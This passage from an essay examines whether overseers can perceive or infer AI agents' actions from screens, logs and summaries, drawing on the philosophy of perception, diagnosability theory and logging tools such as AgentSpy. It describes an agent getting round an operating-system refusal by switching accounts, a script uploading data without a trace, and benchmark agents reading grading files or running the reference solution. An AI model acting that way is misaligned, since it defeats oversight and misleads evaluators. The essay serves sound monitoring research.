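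Experiments with infants also suggest that goals matter more than familiar bodies. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008) showed infants aged six to eight months a hand that cleared obstacles away before taking a ball, and an arm that bent around the obstacles in a way no human arm could. The infants looked longer at the hand that cleared the obstacles. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so the inefficient action seems to have surprised them more than the impossible arm.

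Smortchkova argues that viewers can see a disc's goal even though the disc doesn't want to catch anything. On this account, the disc's path has an outcome even if the disc has no mind, and perception can represent something as goal-directed when it isn't, just as it can represent two equal lines as unequal. The account is reasonable, but it means that a strong impression of purpose doesn't prove that anything has a purpose.

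The most famous evidence for such impressions is some of the weakest evidence about perception. Heider and Simmel (1944) showed people a film in which two triangles and a circle moved around an empty rectangular structure. When asked what had happened, viewers told stories about characters with personalities and complicated aims. Butterfill objects that such reports don't show that anyone perceived an aim. People also talk of seeing what an object is worth or where it came from, but few would conclude that these properties are visible. Heider and Simmel defined "perception" broadly enough to cover every cognitive process that follows sensory stimulation.

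Butterfill looks instead for expectations that are part of the experience and survive a change of belief. If a thumb covers part of a figure so that the rest looks like a triangle, people expect a whole triangle underneath. They go on seeing a triangle each time the thumb returns, even after they have looked underneath and found none. An experiment on agency would need to find an expectation that persists in the same way.

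One study does not rely on what viewers say they see. Pratt and colleagues (2010), whose work Meyer and Baggs describe, had people watch four shapes move around a screen and bounce off one another. One shape changed direction without hitting anything. When one of the four shapes was then altered, viewers noticed sooner if it was the one that had seemed to move itself. So self-started motion attracts attention, but attending to something that moves by itself is very different from seeing what it is trying to do.

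Butterfill concluded in 2015 that we probably couldn't yet know whether people ever perceptually experience one another's mental states. Ten years later, Meyer and Baggs are more hopeful but admit that the difficult work remains. They recommend the approach of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that what reaches the senses already contains the structure a perceiver needs, so she only has to pick it out. To vindicate direct social perception this way, researchers would have to find visible patterns that reliably indicate particular mental states. There is better evidence that people can perceive simple movements as goal-directed. This result is more useful for overseers because it doesn't require the moving thing to have a mind like ours.

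### From bodies to tool calls

Much of the evidence from humans depends on their having bodies. A handwritten "l" looks different before an "n" because the hand is already preparing for the "n". But a delete command in a trajectory can be the same string of characters whether the agent is tidying up, obeying an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, or destroying evidence of a mistake. Pacherie adds that people recognise intentions in others' movements with the same practical knowledge they use to move their own bodies. An overseer has no comparable experience of generating tool calls as a model does.

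In Spaulding's terms, the woman with the phone shows her motor intention but not her plans. An AI agent has no muscles to guide, but it often writes out a plan before it acts, such as "I'll delete the old contracts to free up space." Spaulding doesn't count hearing a person announce what she is going to do as perceiving her intention. Likewise, an overseer's reading of the agent's plan shouldn't count as perceiving its future-directed intention. Whether the text reflects what actually drives the model is a separate question.

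A series of calls can reveal more than a single call. Suppose that after the operating system refuses its deletion command, the agent lists the accounts on the machine, finds one with the right permissions, switches to it and repeats the command. This resembles a hand going round a barrier, and on Anscombe's account the steps would form an order of means and ends. A practised reader may grasp that order at once, without conscious reasoning. But she does so by reading four commands and understanding how each one serves the next, whereas viewers of the discs see a path to a target.

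### A cursor on a live screen

An agent that operates a desktop looks like a better case for perception. Suppose the manager watches the cursor move to last year's invoices, select them, drag them to the bin and empty it. A warning appears halfway through, and the cursor moves to "Continue" and carries on. The scene has a visible mover, a target and an obstacle that the mover gets past, which are the components of a goal-directed action on Smortchkova's account. If people see one disc as chasing another, the manager presumably sees the cursor as heading for the bin.

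Her impression may be more accurate than those produced by Heider and Simmel's film. The triangles' movements were already fixed on film, so nothing on the screen could affect what they did next. The agent's next step depends on what appears on the desktop, and it would not have clicked "Continue" without the warning.

The overseer should trust the finer details of the cursor's movement much less. If the model's call gives only the coordinates of a click, the harness determines how the cursor gets there. The cursor might jump, or it might glide because a designer thought that looked natural. A pause over the "Empty bin" button could look like hesitation when the model was only waiting for a screenshot. Speed and hesitation can be clues to what a person expects or is about to do, but here they may reflect only how the software works. A viewer used to watching people will still find them hard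 to ignore.

The cursor also doesn't show who is acting. As with the vanishing contracts, it could be a colleague or a script, and the manager knows it is the agent only because she knows what is connected to the mouse.

Lingnau and Downing, in *Action Understanding*, separate three things an observer may want to know: what someone is doing, how she is doing it and why. The manager can arguably see what the agent is doing to the invoices, and she can see its route through the menus, but she can't see its reason. The agent may have taken "archive" to mean "remove", in which case she needs to rewrite her instructions. It may have followed an instruction in one of the folder's files to empty the bin, in which case somebody has attacked the company. Or it may have made the archive first and judged the originals redundant, in which case it needs a rule about deleting originals. She could have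 watched every movement of the cursor and still not know which of these problems to deal with.

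## Can something be perceived through a record of it?

The manager saw the cursor only on a screen, and an overseer who reads a log sees even less. Three arguments from the philosophy of perception seem to support the view that both perceive only a record and must infer from it what the agent did. The arguments are mostly about tables, stars and hallucinations, but they apply easily to records. None of them depends on where actions happen or on whether anyone can see an intention.

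### Seeing one thing in virtue of another

Someone who looks at a house from the street sees it in virtue of seeing its front. Frank Jackson used this relation in *Perception* (1977) to define seeing something indirectly. A thing $x$ is a *mediate* object of sight for a person $S$ if

$$S \text{ sees } x \;\wedge\; \exists y\,\big(y \neq x \,\wedge\, S \text{ sees } x \text{ in virtue of seeing } y\big)$$

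Something is an *immediate* object of sight if a person sees it, but not in virtue of seeing anything else. An overseer who watches a deletion on a screen sees a picture, which isn't the deletion itself. If she sees the deletion at all, she sees it in virtue of seeing the picture, so the deletion is at best a mediate object. The conclusion of the separation argument is that she has to infer the deletion.

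That last step doesn't follow. By Jackson's definition, a person does see a mediate object, and someone in the street doesn't have to infer the house from its front. Jackson's standard for seeing something immediately is also so strict that ordinary objects fail it. In 1977 he thought people see even tables in virtue of seeing mental items called sense-data, a view he later gave up. If that view were right, a manager standing beside a clerk at a shredder would not see the shredding immediately either.

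Calling perception "direct" can be a metaphysical claim, that a person's immediate object of awareness is the physical thing itself, or an epistemological one, that she doesn't need to infer the thing. Griffiths (2016), in *An argument against the conjunction of direct realism and the standard causal picture*, complains that much of the literature defending direct perception fails to keep the two claims apart. Griffiths argues that the metaphysical claim is incompatible with the usual scientific account, in which a chain of causes runs from the object through the eye to the brain. Even if that is right, it applies to the shredder as much as to the screen, and it doesn't show that anyone has to infer the shredding.

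Still, the front of a house is part of the house, whereas a record is not part of the event it records. Someone who sees a restaurant bill learns from it that the diners had oysters, but she doesn't see any oysters. So anyone who thinks we can perceive events through records has to explain why some records are more like the front of a house than like a bill.

### Starlight and yesterday's log

The time-gap argument starts from the claim that people can see only what exists at the time they see it. A star may have burnt out long before its light arrives, so a person looking up must be seeing something other than the star, such as an image of it. Light from a tree across the road also takes time to arrive, so the same would be true of the tree. An overseer who opens a log in the morning seems an even clearer case, because the deletion it records is over and only the log is in front of her.

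The usual reply is that we see the star as it was. On this view, the delay is part of how vision works and gives us no reason to think we see something other than the star. Yetter-Chappell (2017), in *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, extends this reply to film. She sees a hawk outside her window with a tiny lag, in a mirror with a longer one, and on a phone that uses its camera as a mirror with perhaps a longer one still. On an old phone the lag may be noticeable. These are differences of degree, and she doesn't think any of them could mark the point where seeing stops. She concludes that someone who watches a film of Kennedy shaking hands with Khrushchev can literally see Kennedy.

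*Some Photographic Images Are Transparent* (Moon, 2018) argues that a long enough delay rules out seeing, because seeing in the normal sense happens in real time. If everything you saw reached you a minute late, you would already be on the ground when you saw the car that hit you, and Moon is reluctant to say that you genuinely saw it. Moon also imagines a telescope trained on a mirror twelve light-hours away, which would show a parent her son playing yesterday. If she told people "I see my son", they would think she meant that she sees him as he is now. As for stars, whose light takes years to reach us, Moon suggests that in the traditional sense a star is a twinkling point of light, and the twinkling is happening now.

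This treatment of stars seems strained, since an astronomer who watches a star explode reports an explosion, not a twinkle. The car is a better example, but there the delay mainly removes the chance to jump clear, much as an overseer watching a recording mainly loses the chance to intervene. Moon accepts that delayed seeing is a kind of seeing. A more worrying difference is that a log, unlike light on its way from a star, can be altered before anyone sees it if it is stored on a disk that other programs can write to.

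### The same record without the event

This worry leads to the third argument, modelled on the argument from hallucination. Someone could hallucinate a cup and be unable to tell the experience apart from seeing one. She isn't aware of a real cup when she hallucinates. Since the two experiences seem exactly alike, the argument concludes that she isn't directly aware of a cup when there is one, either. Similarly, a log could contain exactly the same lines even if nobody had deleted anything, because a bug produced them or somebody typed them in. An overseer reading that log would perceive only text. Her experience would be the same with a genuine log, so the argument concludes that she perceives only text then, too.

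Disjunctivists, whose theory Haddock adapted to raised arms, deny that two experiences that seem alike must have the same kind of object. On their view, an overseer watching a live feed could be seeing files disappear, even though she would see only a mock-up if somebody had swapped the feed for an animation.

This reply shows that the possibility of a fake doesn't rule out perception through a genuine record. It doesn't show that reading a log is perception, and it doesn't help the overseer tell whether her log is genuine. This second limitation is serious because a false log entry takes seconds to type, whereas convincing hallucinations of cups are rare.

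However, checking whether a record is genuine is different from inferring an event from it. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) makes this point about photographs. Regina Rini had suggested that once fakes are common, a photograph may give us only testimony, because we rely on the honesty of whoever shows it to us. Magnus replies that the viewer can investigate the photograph's history herself, and that even if she takes somebody's word that it is unedited, nobody has to tell her what is in it. Similarly, the manager might need an engineer to assure her that a screen recording is authentic, but she can then watch the invoices disappear.

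### Seeing through photographs

None of these arguments shows that a record always hides the event behind it, but the replies don't say which records let anyone see an event. The best-known attempt to do so is by the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argues in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that photographs are transparent, meaning that we see through them to the things in them. He insists that "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves" in old photographs. He classes cameras with mirrors, telescopes and microscopes as aids to vision, and holds that photographs help us see into the past as mirrors help us see round corners.

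Paintings are different, according to Walton, because they depend on the scene through the painter's beliefs about it. If a woman had smiled instead of frowning, both her photograph and an accurate portrait of her would have looked different. But the portrait would have changed only because the painter noticed the smile, while the photograph would have changed whatever the photographer believed. I will use *independence condition* to mean this requirement that a record depend on the scene independently of anyone's beliefs about it.

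Magnus traces the idea to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that a picture contains "nothing which the artist has not seen before you", while a photograph may contain things nobody had noticed. This is one reason an overseer might want a screen recording. If a strange window opens in a corner of the desktop for half a second, the recording will include it, even though no one decided it was worth recording.

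Walton saw that the independence condition wasn't enough. He imagined a machine that detects the light from a scene and prints a description of it in words. The printout doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the scene, but he thought it obvious that a person reading it would not see the scene. He explained the difference by the mistakes people are likely to make. Someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, might take it for a barn, because houses and barns really are alike. Someone reading a description might take a house for a hearse, because the words are alike. Magnus's earlier blog post *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022) quotes more of Walton's pairs, including "cat" and "cot" and "madam" and "madman". So a transparent record must also meet a *similarity condition*, which requires that things that are easy to confuse in the record really are similar.

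Each condition has met with objections. Yetter-Chappell rejects the independence condition and imagines a painter called Harold, who has a perfect visual memory and cannot imagine anything he hasn't seen. He paints exactly what he believes was in front of him, he is always right, and his paintings look just like photographs. It is unclear why we could see the Obamas through a photograph but not through Harold's matching painting, when both track the scene equally well. She also imagines the population of New Jersey performing a digital camera's steps by hand. Their beliefs would play a part in producing the picture, but that doesn't seem to stop us from seeing the scene through it.

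Edwin Martin objected that the independence condition lets in too much. Walton reports in *Looking Again through Photographs* that Martin pointed out that seismograph traces and footprints are as mechanical as photographs, yet we obviously don't see an earthquake through a seismograph trace or a walker through footprints. The similarity condition may exclude some seismograph traces, but it doesn't obviously exclude footprints, because people confuse the prints of two boots when the boots are alike. This needn't refute Walton, since, as Magnus notes, he claimed only that a mechanical connection is part of what seeing requires. But it means a record could meet both of his conditions and still be only a trace.

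### Why a machine-written log is not a photograph

A logging program works much like Walton's imaginary printer. When the script deletes an invoice, the operating system can record the deletion whether or not anyone believes it happened. A programmer decided which events to record and how to word the entries, but her beliefs were about file systems in general, not this company's invoices. Magnus similarly says that the beliefs of an image generator's engineers about algorithms and data sets affect a generated picture of Abraham Lincoln, but their beliefs about Lincoln don't. So machine-written text can pass the independence condition.

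A text log fails the similarity condition because a single character can change which event it describes. "300 files deleted" is easy to misread as "3000 files deleted", which is ten times as many. Someone watching the folder might mistake 300 vanishing files for 320, but is unlikely to mistake them for 3,000. An address that is wrong by one digit may belong to a machine on another continent. Text can also make similar events look different. Several commands can delete the same folder, and they may have almost no letters in common.

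Adding pictures doesn't necessarily solve this. When Magnus asked an image generator for "Ehbruham Lynkon" in a funny hat, the result looked little like Lincoln. A request to another generator for "karl marks" produced, among other things, a street scene and a jar of ointment. The mistakes in these images came from the spelling in the prompts. A dashboard that animates an agent's run from a text log would have the same weakness. If a stray character made a folder name in the log wrong, the animation would show the wrong folder emptying and look just as convincing.

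### Where is the thing in the picture?

Many philosophers think Walton's conditions are still too easy to meet. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll argued that to see something, a person must know roughly where it is in relation to herself, and a photograph of Lincoln doesn't tell anyone where Lincoln is. Walton replied with the example of someone who looks at a carnation through a long series of mirrors. She has no idea which direction the carnation is in, but she still seems to see it.

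Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), keep the idea that location matters but drop the requirement that the viewer know anything about it. They borrow a notion of information from Fred Dretske. A thermometer's reading $R$ carries information about the temperature $T$ of the room it is in because

$$P(T = 72 \mid R = 72) \gg P(T = 72 \mid R \neq 72)$$

and because the reading would have been different if the temperature had been. This is true whether or not anyone trusts the thermometer. Cohen and Meskin's proposal is that a person sees a thing through some visual process only if that kind of process carries information about where the thing is in relation to her. Mirrors pass, even in a long series, since moving the carnation would change the image. But a person can carry a photograph across the room, changing her position relative to its subject, and the photograph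 stays the same.

Live video fails as well. Even if a camera is wired to just one screen, somebody could use a longer cable to move the screen twenty feet without changing the picture. Cohen and Meskin therefore call photographs "spatially agnostic informants", which show us how things look but not where they are. They think this is why photographs are so useful, because we can learn from them about things we are in no position to see.

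De Asis, in *The Return of Photographs as Genuine Prostheses*, defends photographs against this proposal, and Moon and Yetter-Chappell offer counterexamples. Moon points out that if a mirror moves away from you, the image in it recedes at twice the mirror's speed, so if you walked after the image at that speed, you could keep the same view while your distance from the object changed. In Yetter-Chappell's example, a woman has artificial eyes that send signals wirelessly to her brain. A friend steals them while she sleeps and leaves them on his kitchen table. When she wakes, she doesn't know where the kitchen is, but it would be odd to say she has gone blind.

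The location requirement fits software especially badly. A file is stored somewhere on a server's disks, but no way of viewing it shows a person where it is in relation to her. So by Cohen and Meskin's test, nobody has ever seen a file disappear, even one they deleted themselves. One could accept that, but then the test doesn't distinguish watching a folder from reading a log, which is the distinction that matters to an overseer.

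Cohen and Meskin better explain why people trust certain records. They say we treat a photograph as evidence because we recognise it as a photograph and believe that photographs generally carry information about how things look. A drawing in a bird guide can earn similar trust, although an artist made it. A log could too, if its readers had good reason to think logs of that kind are accurate, whether or not anyone sees anything through them.

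### Observing and detecting

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about instruments. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen compared the vapour trail of a jet with the track in a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a line of droplets. Someone who sees only the trail could see the jet itself if she were nearer, but she couldn't see the particle from any distance. Van Fraassen concluded that scientists use the chamber to *detect* the particle but *observe* only the droplets.

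Deleting a file seems to be on the particle's side of this line, because it changes charge or magnetisation on the disk, which no one could see however close they stood. The clerk's shredding is on the other side, even if the manager learns of it only from a bag of paper strips, because she could have walked in and watched.

Ian Hacking thought this gave the unaided eye too much importance. In *Do We See Through a Microscope?* (1981), he argued that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things with it, such as injecting a fluid into a cell and watching the cell change. He also described small dense bodies in blood platelets that show up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments use quite different physical processes, so it would be an absurd coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

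An overseer can apply both of Hacking's ideas. She can delete a test file herself and check that it disappears from the folder window, and she can compare the window with the system-level record. The comparison helps only if the two records don't share a source of error. Comparing the agent's summary with its trajectory wouldn't help, because they share one.

Dudley Shapere went furthest in separating observation from eyesight. *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) examines astrophysicists' claim that they could directly observe the core of the sun. Light from the core takes many thousands of years to reach the surface because the gas on the way keeps absorbing and re-emitting it. Neutrinos, which hardly interact with matter, fly straight out and reach the earth in about eight minutes. Raymond Davis tried to detect them using a huge tank of cleaning fluid in a South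 Dakota gold mine. Occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into a radioactive argon atom, which his team could count. For Shapere, scientists directly observe something if information from it reaches a suitable receptor without interference.

Observation in this sense can involve a great deal of inference. Physicists need a whole theory of neutrinos to learn about the sun's core from a count of argon atoms. They can also be wrong about whether anything interferes with the neutrinos on the way. Davis found only about a third of the neutrinos he expected, and physicists later established that many of them change in transit into types his tank couldn't register. Shapere's account therefore suits the question of whether a record comes straight from the event, which overseers often care about more than perception. A system-level record of a deletion may well come straight from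 it, because the operating system that carries out the deletion can also write the record.

### Four records of one deletion

The table applies these tests to the deletion of the original invoices. Its text log is the system-level record, because the deletion doesn't appear in the trajectory.

| Test | Live screen, with the folder open | Recording of that screen, watched the next day | Machine-written text log | Model-written summary |
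|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it have been different if the script had kept the originals? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it independent of anyone's beliefs about the event? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Do likely mistakes follow real similarities? | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Does it carry the files' location relative to the viewer? | No | No | No | No |
| Does the viewer get it in real time? | Yes | No | Usually not | No |
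| Could anyone have seen the event itself with the naked eye? | No | No | No | No |
| Does information arrive from the event without interference? | Yes, if the window is accurate | Yes, if nobody has edited it | Yes, if nobody has altered it | No |

Walton's conditions favour the two screens over the log, and Yetter-Chappell has no objection to the recording being a day old. Moon would count only the live screen as seeing in the normal sense. Cohen and Meskin would count neither, and van Fraassen would say that the manager observes a screen and detects a deletion. Shapere would probably rank the log at least as high as the screens, because it may involve fewer steps between the event and the record. Some of this disagreement is about the word "see", which Cohen and Meskin admit is not worth arguing about. But the choice of test has practical consequences. An overseer who wants to grasp what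 happened quickly has reason to prefer the recording, and one who has to establish exactly which files were deleted should probably start with the log.

The summary fails even before Walton's conditions are applied, because it would have read "I archived last year's invoices" even if the originals had survived. Its second entry is "doubtful" because it isn't clear that a language model has beliefs. If it has something close enough to beliefs, the summary is like a painting, since it depends on what the model took to have happened. If not, a summary could satisfy the independence condition, but it would still be a description. Even a model as reliable as Harold would still be telling the manager about the deletion if it wrote sentences.

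The answer for the screens is only "partly" because a photograph of a house resembles the house, but a file doesn't look like anything, and its icon is a drawing that a program puts on the screen. *On virtual transparency* concludes that virtual reality, a related case, is not transparent as a medium, although particular uses of it may be. A folder window seems to be mixed in a similar way. It preserves how many files there are and the order in which they vanish. It is much worse at showing *which* files they are, because it identifies them by name, and the manager could easily confuse invoice 0117 with invoice 0171. The similarity that matters to the manager is between the invoices, and those two might be for different customers and very different sums, even if a file's name is a real feature of it and files with similar names really are similar in that respect.

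Text logs also do better than the table suggests when they record text. A tool call is a string of characters, and the trajectory reproduces it. Someone who misreads a folder's name in the trajectory could have misread it in the original call too, so the similarity condition is met. Magnus notes that a mechanical connection survives copying. Readers of an 1890s magazine saw a printed reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype of Lincoln, and if they could see him in the daguerreotype, they could see him in the magazine. By the same reasoning, an overseer who reads an accurate copy of a call is reading the call. This reasoning usually doesn't apply to the call's results, since a phrase like "archive created" only describes what a script did.

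## What do logs record, and when is that enough to know what was done?

Whether or not reading a log counts as perceiving, an overseer can learn from it what an agent did only if the log would have been different had the agent done something else. The manager could not discover the upload from the trajectory of the invoice run, however carefully she read it, because the harness would have written the same four entries if the script had packed the invoices and stopped there.

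It helps to treat logging as a function from runs to records. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of runs that could have happened, $L(r)$ the record that run $r$ leaves, and $A(r)$ the fact the overseer wants to know, such as whether the script uploaded the archive. She can recover $A$ from the record only if, for all runs $r$ and $r'$ in $\mathcal{R}$,

$$L(r) = L(r') \;\Rightarrow\; A(r) = A(r')$$

Logs are enough to determine what an agent did if runs with different actions always produce different records. If two runs with different actions produce the same record, an overseer can't tell from that record alone which of the two actions the agent took.

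The condition applies to one action at a time. The manager can tell from the same trajectory that the agent asked to run the script, because otherwise the second entry would have been different. So calling a log complete means little without saying which actions it is complete for.

The answer also depends on which runs belong in $\mathcal{R}$. If the manager has read the script and knows that it always uploads what it packs, she can leave out the runs in which it only packs, and can then infer the upload from the entry "archive created". If she has to include runs in which somebody edited the log afterwards, she can infer almost nothing from it. This is another form of the argument from hallucination. To answer it in practice, she needs a reason to leave those runs out, such as knowing that the agent's programs could not write to the log.

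### Faults that show up later

Engineers have studied a similar condition since the 1990s. They model a machine or network as a discrete-event system, which moves from state to state in separate steps, and ask whether an observer who sees only some of the steps can detect a fault. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995) gave the standard definition in *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems*. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) restates it informally: a fault is not diagnosable if two endless runs produce the same sequence of observable actions and only one of them contains the fault. This is the recovery condition applied to whole runs, except that the observer must detect the fault within some finite delay rather than immediately.

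In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) defines what an observer knows as whatever is true in every run compatible with what she has seen so far, and illustrates this with four small systems. In each, a step can produce a routine entry or a warning, but an error never gets an entry of its own.

- In one system, warnings begin two steps after any error and never stop. An observer who sees a warning knows that there was an error.
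- In another, routine entries simply continue after an error, so she never finds out.
- In a third, the step with the error produces a blank, and routine entries then resume. An observer who counts the steps notices the blank and knows.
- In the last, warnings always follow an error, but any number of routine entries may come first. She will find out eventually, but at no point before a warning can she rule an error out.

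As a record of the upload, the invoice run's trajectory is like the system in which nothing ever shows. Numbering a log's entries makes it more like the system with the blank, because a missing number shows that an entry is gone. Agents that can schedule programs to run later are like the last system, because an overseer who finds nothing wrong in tonight's log knows only that nothing has shown up yet.

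A monitor in Bollig's sense can therefore report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the observations so far don't settle it. A tool that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" has to give every unsettled case one of those labels, and an overseer can't tell afterwards which cases were unsettled.

Bollig also describes the opposite goal, called opacity. A system is opaque about a secret event if the observer never knows that the event has occurred. Designers may want opacity to protect someone's privacy, but people who write malicious scripts want it too. The archive script prints nothing about the upload, so anyone who reads only the trajectory won't know it happened, even though no entry was falsified.

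### Why a summary can't add to its log

Suppose the agent's closing summary of a run $r$ depends only on the log $L(r)$, so that $S(r) = h(L(r))$ for some function $h$. Two runs with the same log then have the same summary, so anything a reader could recover from the summary, she could also recover from the log. But she can't recover everything in the log from the summary, because many logs lead to the same summary. For example, "I archived last year's invoices and notified the accountant" could describe a run of four calls or forty.

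A similar result holds when records give only probabilities. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(A;S) \le I(A;L)$$

for any summary computed from $L$. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but this doesn't get round the inequality, since the random choices have nothing to do with what the script did. General knowledge doesn't get round it either. A model that knew how often such scripts upload files might add a warning to its summary, and a manager who didn't know this could find the warning useful. But the model would be just as likely to add it after a harmless run with the same log.

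The one exception is when the model writes its summary from a fuller log than the overseer has. For example, a Codex user can't read most of the model's chain of thought, so a summary that draws on it may contain information missing from the user's log.

Economists reached a related conclusion about employees. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who can't see how hard a repairman works. She sees only how long the machine runs before it breaks down, which also depends on luck. Call the repairman's effort $a$, the outcome $x$ and some further signal $y$. The further signal adds nothing to what she can infer about his effort if the joint probability of the two signals has the form

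$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x,a)$$

Here effort affects the probabilities only through the factor that contains $x$, so once the employer knows $x$, learning $y$ can't change her view of $a$. Likewise, a manager who has read an accurate trajectory ($x$) learns nothing more about $a$ from a summary ($y$) computed from it.

Holmstrom's main result is that any signal for which the equation fails is worth having, however noisy, provided it costs nothing. In his example, the machine can also break because of a part the repairman doesn't look after, and both the repairman and the employer can be better off if the repairman's pay depends on which part failed. The result is about designing contracts, and it isn't obvious what would count as paying an AI agent, but the point about inference doesn't depend on payment.

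Since checking usually does take time or money, Holmstrom also considers signals that the employer consults only when the outcome is bad, or at random. A manager who opened the system-level record only when something looked wrong would not have opened it after the invoice run, because the archive was there and the mail server had accepted the email. Random checks might have found the upload.

### An alert after the invoice run

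The difference between an informative record and an uninformative one is easy to see with numbers. These are invented. Suppose that 2 percent of runs like this one upload the archive. Write $U$ for an upload and $T$ for the trajectory that the manager reads. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(U \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(T \mid U)\,P(U) + P(T \mid \neg U)\,P(\neg U)}$$

The trajectory looks the same whether or not there was an upload, so $P(T \mid U) = P(T \mid \neg U)$. The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and the chance of an upload stays at 2 percent, even if she rereads the trajectory or asks three different models to summarise it.

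Now suppose that the company's network has an alert that fires in 99 percent of the runs that upload and in 5 percent of those that don't. Of 10,000 runs, 200 upload, and the alert fires in 198 of them. It also fires in 490 of the other 9,800. So when the manager sees the alert, the chance of an upload is

$$\frac{198}{198 + 490} \approx 29\%$$

Most of these alerts are false, but given this one, the chance of an upload is about fourteen times what it was before. Without an alert, the chance drops to about 1 in 4,700.

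The table also includes a system-level record. Suppose this record shows that the script's program opened the archive and then contacted an unfamiliar server. Suppose also that such entries appear in every run with an upload and in one in a thousand runs without one.

| What the manager has | Chance of getting it if the script uploads | Chance of getting it if the script doesn't | Chance of an upload, given that she has it |
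|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The same | The same | 2% |
| The trajectory | The same | The same | 2% |
| A network alert | 99% | 5% | 29% |
| No network alert | 1% | 95% | 0.02% |
| The system-level entries | 100% | 0.1% | 95% |

The alert and the entries together don't necessarily take her above 95 percent. If the alert fired because a program detected that same connection in the same record, it adds no information to the record, just as the summary adds none to the trajectory.

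The trajectory would have been much more useful for other questions, such as whether the agent had ever opened the script to read it. The manager could have found that out from the trajectory almost at once, whereas the system-level record might have shown only that some program had opened the file.

### Logging from inside the agent's program

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing tools by where they observe the agent. Some record events inside the program that runs the agent, some record what reaches the operating system, and some try to connect the two.

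A detailed example of logging from inside is the format that AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) propose in *AgentTrace*. They too treat logging as a mapping, from an event and its context to a structured record. Each record belongs to one of three "surfaces":

- The operational surface covers calls to the agent program's own functions, with their arguments, results and timing. One entry marks the start of each call and another its completion or failure.
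- The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the model, including prompts, replies and any reasoning that the software can extract from them.
- The contextual surface covers dealings with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and files.

The outer layer of every record contains an identifier, the surface, the time, and two codes, one for the run and one for the step. A reader can use these codes to match a piece of reasoning to the call it came with. Ordinary logs often keep reasoning and calls in separate files with nothing to link them.

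AlSayyad and colleagues require the records to be faithful to the agent's behaviour, but their design limits how faithful they can be. AgentTrace stores summaries of a function's arguments and results, so two calls that differ only in a detail the summaries omit will produce the same entry. It captures web requests by modifying common programming libraries while the agent runs, and a separate script with its own upload program bypasses those libraries. In the invoice run, AgentTrace would probably give the manager a better-organised trajectory that still lacked the upload. The paper describes the software but does not test how much of a run it captures.

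### Recording from outside: AgentSpy

A log made outside the agent doesn't depend on what the harness reports. Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy to make one. It runs the agent in a dedicated virtual machine and records the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by the agent and every program it starts. A separate tool logs the network traffic. Recording begins once the machine is ready and ends before AgentSpy copies the results out.

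AgentSpy leaves out very frequent calls whose entries would not name a file, a program or a host. Most of these calls operate on files that a program has already opened, so the log shows that a program opened a file but generally not what it read or wrote. This is why the manager in the example reached only 95 percent. A harmless script that opened the archive to check it and then contacted a server to look for updates could leave much the same entries as an upload.

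To compare runs, AgentSpy condenses each log into a graph. A point in the centre stands for the whole run, and lines connect it to each command the agent ran, each file it used and each host it contacted, with a count on every line. The software converts the counts to proportions and measures how similar two runs $a$ and $b$ are for each type of resource:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_r \min\big(p_a(r),\, p_b(r)\big)}{\sum_r \max\big(p_a(r),\, p_b(r)\big)}$$

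Here $p_a(r)$ is resource $r$'s share of run $a$'s activity of that type. The result is 1 if the two runs used the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 if they had none in common.

The graph is a summary that doesn't keep the order of events. A program that reads a secret file and then contacts a server may have sent the secret, while one that finished with the server before opening the file can't have. Both runs can produce the same graph, so an investigator would need the full log to tell them apart.

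Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on 77 tasks from a public benchmark. Each task includes tests of whether the agent solved it, along with instructions, reference documents and scripts from developers to guide the agent. The researchers used the Codex harness to run every task three times with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. As a first check, they compared sets of three runs of one task with sets that mixed in runs of a very different task. The graphs in the unmixed sets were more similar in 92.2 percent of comparisons, so the graphs reflect what the agent was working on.

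They then looked for behaviour that can go unnoticed when a test passes, using the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed. Two authors independently read AgentSpy's report on each combination and flagged the combination if any run showed such behaviour. They disagreed about only two combinations.

| What they found | Combinations flagged, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 (18%) |
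| Of these, reading the files that grade the task | 6 (7%) |
| Reaching the result without some or all of the developers' guidance | 15 (17%) |

The clearest finding is about the grading files, since an agent either opened them or didn't. All six cases came from the DeepSeek model. In two combinations, the same model ran the benchmark's own scripted solution instead of working out the answer. An overseer who looked only at test results would have counted all of these as successes.

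The other figures depend more on judgement. In one run flagged for unrelated activity, the agent was checking a bibliography for invented entries and searched for the titles on DuckDuckGo. The task didn't ask for a web search, but searching for a title is a fairly natural way to check whether a publication exists. Ignoring guidance can also be harmless if the agent has a good method of its own. Because one run in three was enough for a flag, the share of individual runs with these behaviours could be considerably lower than these figures.

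The comparison was also with tests rather than trajectories, so the 18 percent shows how little an overseer learns from a passing result. It doesn't measure how much trajectories leave out. If an agent uses an ordinary command to display a grading file, the trajectory contains that command.

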